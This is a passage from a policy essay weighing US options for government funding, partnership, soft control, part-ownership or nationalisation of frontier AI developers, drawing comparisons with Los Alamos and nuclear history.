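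Computing widens the gap. Nvidia earned about $108 billion from data centres in one quarter, based on figures in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). That revenue came from customers worldwide, but it is more than three times what the 41 centres spent in a year. Generous and colleagues mention a single computer that Microsoft and OpenAI were then discussing, which would cost $100 billion.

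If one developer spent $20 billion a year on research and training, turning it into an FFRDC would raise total FFRDC spending by about 63 per cent. Congress could afford this, since it spends far more on defence, but it would have to approve the money every year. The present system could support a laboratory that tests models, but one that trains them would need either a much larger budget than any existing centre has or permission to keep selling its product.

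### A partnership with allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the companies share the cost. The governments would first agree on a pilot project and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips. The partnership would use the chips to build a computing centre, probably in the United States, with American security agencies guarding it. It would then train one frontier model, testing it throughout. If that went well, the governments would pay for larger models, and the remaining private and national projects could eventually join. Chipmakers might then, for a time, sell their best chips only to the partnership.

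Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and an American government project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The government project comes first on security and the private one on feasibility. If all seven count equally, the partnership is well ahead and the other two tie. But the partnership comes last on feasibility, and its other rankings matter little if it can't be built.

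The rankings also depend on the assumption that allies would restrain the United States. Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions, while allies could complain or leave. An ally that left could withhold future money, and the Netherlands or Taiwan could withhold equipment or chips the project needed. But the existing computers and model weights would stay in the United States. A joint veto over training or release would be a stronger check, though it might cause deadlock.

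Countries without a leading developer have another reason to cooperate. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* argues that national champions struggle to raise risk capital and to sell outside their home market, even with state support. It proposes a joint company, modelled on the European aircraft maker Airbus, that could do both. Belfield considers a partnership without the United States possible but second best, partly because East Asian allies depend on American military protection.

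### Control without ownership

A government can gain much of an owner's power over an AI company without buying it, which analysts call "soft nationalization". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages. Officials first require information about models and computing centres. They then require companies to get permission for some training or releases. In the last stage, companies do classified work in secure facilities, and the government gets priority access to their computers and chips. A full takeover would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

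The United States has already taken several of these steps. In early 2026 the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's ban on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop these limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). The act was passed in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War, and Belfield notes that it mainly lets officials put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Using it to change what a product will do would have extended it considerably.

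Later in the year, the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model. Officials believed somebody had found a way around its safeguards, reportedly after an alert from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concludes that the companies and officials improvised the decision because nobody had settled who had the authority to make it.

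The Cairo Review listed a model with a dangerous new hacking ability among the events it expected to lead to tighter control. The encryption weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December fit that description, and the NSA reportedly responded by asking for a pause. Such requests are quick, and private investors keep paying for the research, but a company that depends on the government for contracts, chips and permits may not feel free to refuse. At Los Alamos, the government at least signs a contract stating what it wants and what it will pay.

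### Shares, takeovers and a single project

Some politicians want the public to own part of the AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half share in the largest AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Sanders said the public would not pay for the shares. Fortune reported that companies with other businesses would first have to separate them from AI.

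If half of these companies is worth $7 trillion, buying all of them would cost about $14 trillion, or 440 times what the FFRDCs spent on research and development in 2025. Taking them without payment would lead to long lawsuits, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The President would probably also need Congress's approval. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely for these reasons, and because the government has little recent experience of running large companies.

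A takeover would be cheaper if the companies failed. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning failed developers into national laboratories under democratic control. They observe that models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. This helps explain why a developer might fail, but it is also a reason not to buy one, because the government would soon have to pay for a new model, just after private investors had decided that doing so was not worth the money.

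Others want a single national project from the start. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The government would presumably own the computers and weights, as it owned Los Alamos, but it could hire a contractor to employ the scientists. It would also have to decide what to do about the hundreds of millions of people and businesses that already use AI companies' products.

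### Would state control be safer?

Security is the best argument for a government project. The state can vet people more thoroughly than any company, and one computing centre is easier to guard than several. Belfield thinks companies will not adopt the strictest measures unless the government requires them of everyone, because each would lose staff to its rivals and fall behind them. Under such measures, many researchers would have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. But spies got into the government's wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and three pacifists reached the uranium store at its Y-12 plant. If a single project held all the best models and methods, they could all be stolen at once.

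A single project would also end the race between American companies, which must satisfy investors and launch products before their money runs out. Its director could delay a model without losing customers to a competitor. But the race with other countries would continue and might speed up. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* already declares that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". A government project would confirm to China that American AI was a military programme. Similarly, Hatz reports that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

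Supporters of a national or allied project reply that a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. How much time it has depends on the size of the lead. A project six months ahead can spend four months on extra safety work and stay in front, but one three months ahead cannot. Spies can shorten the lead, so this argument also depends on the claim that the project would be secure.

Left-wing supporters of public ownership are mainly concerned with accountability. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* asks who will own and control a future shaped by AI. Gibbons criticizes the nuclear comparison but also accepts that the heads of a few companies make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people.

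But public ownership can leave just as few people in charge. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues from the left that elites can keep control of a publicly owned technology. The Manhattan Project was publicly owned, and the government hid it from the vice-president and nearly all of Congress. Belfield warns that a national AI project could be misused to undermine democracy. If a single project replaced competing companies, customers who disliked its model could no longer switch to another, and researchers who objected to its conduct could no longer join a competitor.

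A state-sponsored laboratory would also make military use harder to refuse. Anthropic could reject certain uses in 2026 because it owned its models. A contractor running a government laboratory could resign, but the laboratory would continue under another operator, as the Draper Laboratory did after leaving MIT. Supporters of state control can reasonably reply that elected officials, not a company's managers, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful technology. That is a good argument for Congress to write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Without such a law, a government project would transfer the decision to the officials who want to use the technology.

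Free-market critics expect politics to damage the research as well. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both full nationalisation and government shareholdings, and prefers taxes or general regulation. It argues that companies would try to please politicians rather than customers, and cites OECD reports of political interference in state-owned enterprises. AI companies already lobby heavily, so private ownership only partly protects against political pressure. Tech Policy Press's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns that a company might welcome a small state shareholding as "political insurance".

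A large shareholding would also give the government a financial reason to approve dangerous models. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership ties the public interest to corporate profit. If officials blocked a release and the companies' shares fell by 10 per cent, a $7 trillion public fund would lose $700 billion on paper, and any payments that voters expected from it might shrink. An independent regulator could still block the model, but it would be under far more pressure than the Energy Department's inspectors, whose department's only competing interest is getting its warheads on schedule.

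Losing researchers may be the greatest practical risk. The Cairo Review argues that China has avoided taking over its leading AI companies partly because a nationalised laboratory could lose its best people and fall behind. A secret American project would also exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies rely, and it could not offer the freedom to publish that the proposed testing laboratory would. Oppenheimer's recruits accepted secrecy in 1943, but they were working to win a war, and no rival employer was offering them shares.

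### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison is most useful for the supply of materials, with advanced chips in place of plutonium and enriched uranium. Belfield points out that chips are in some ways easier to control. Each item on one international list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas for many steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies can do the work. A government or alliance that controlled those steps could decide who trained the largest models without owning any AI developers.

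Nuclear history also shows that a contractor's civilian employees can do secret work for decades. But the government was involved at Los Alamos from the start. CSIS contrasts frontier AI, which private companies developed, with nuclear weapons and the early internet, which the Defense Department played a large role in developing. Taking over an AI company would disrupt its customers, investors and suppliers, so even a well-planned takeover could slow the research it was meant to secure.

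Civilian demand may make a state AI project unnecessary. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay on an online forum, compares AI to electricity, which every army depends on but governments mostly buy as customers. A reader replied in a comment that nobody can steal an electricity industry by copying a file. A thief who copied the weights of a very powerful model would have the most expensive part of the work. That gives the state a stronger reason to guard the weights, but it does not show that the government must also employ the researchers or choose the products.

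Pace is the hardest difference for a government laboratory to overcome. The Energy Department has traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD plan new AI chips every year, according to *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024). Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, as Generous and colleagues note. The government can wait that long because it is the only customer and the old warhead still works. An AI laboratory that bought its computers on a six-year cycle would be using chips several generations old by the time the next machine arrived.
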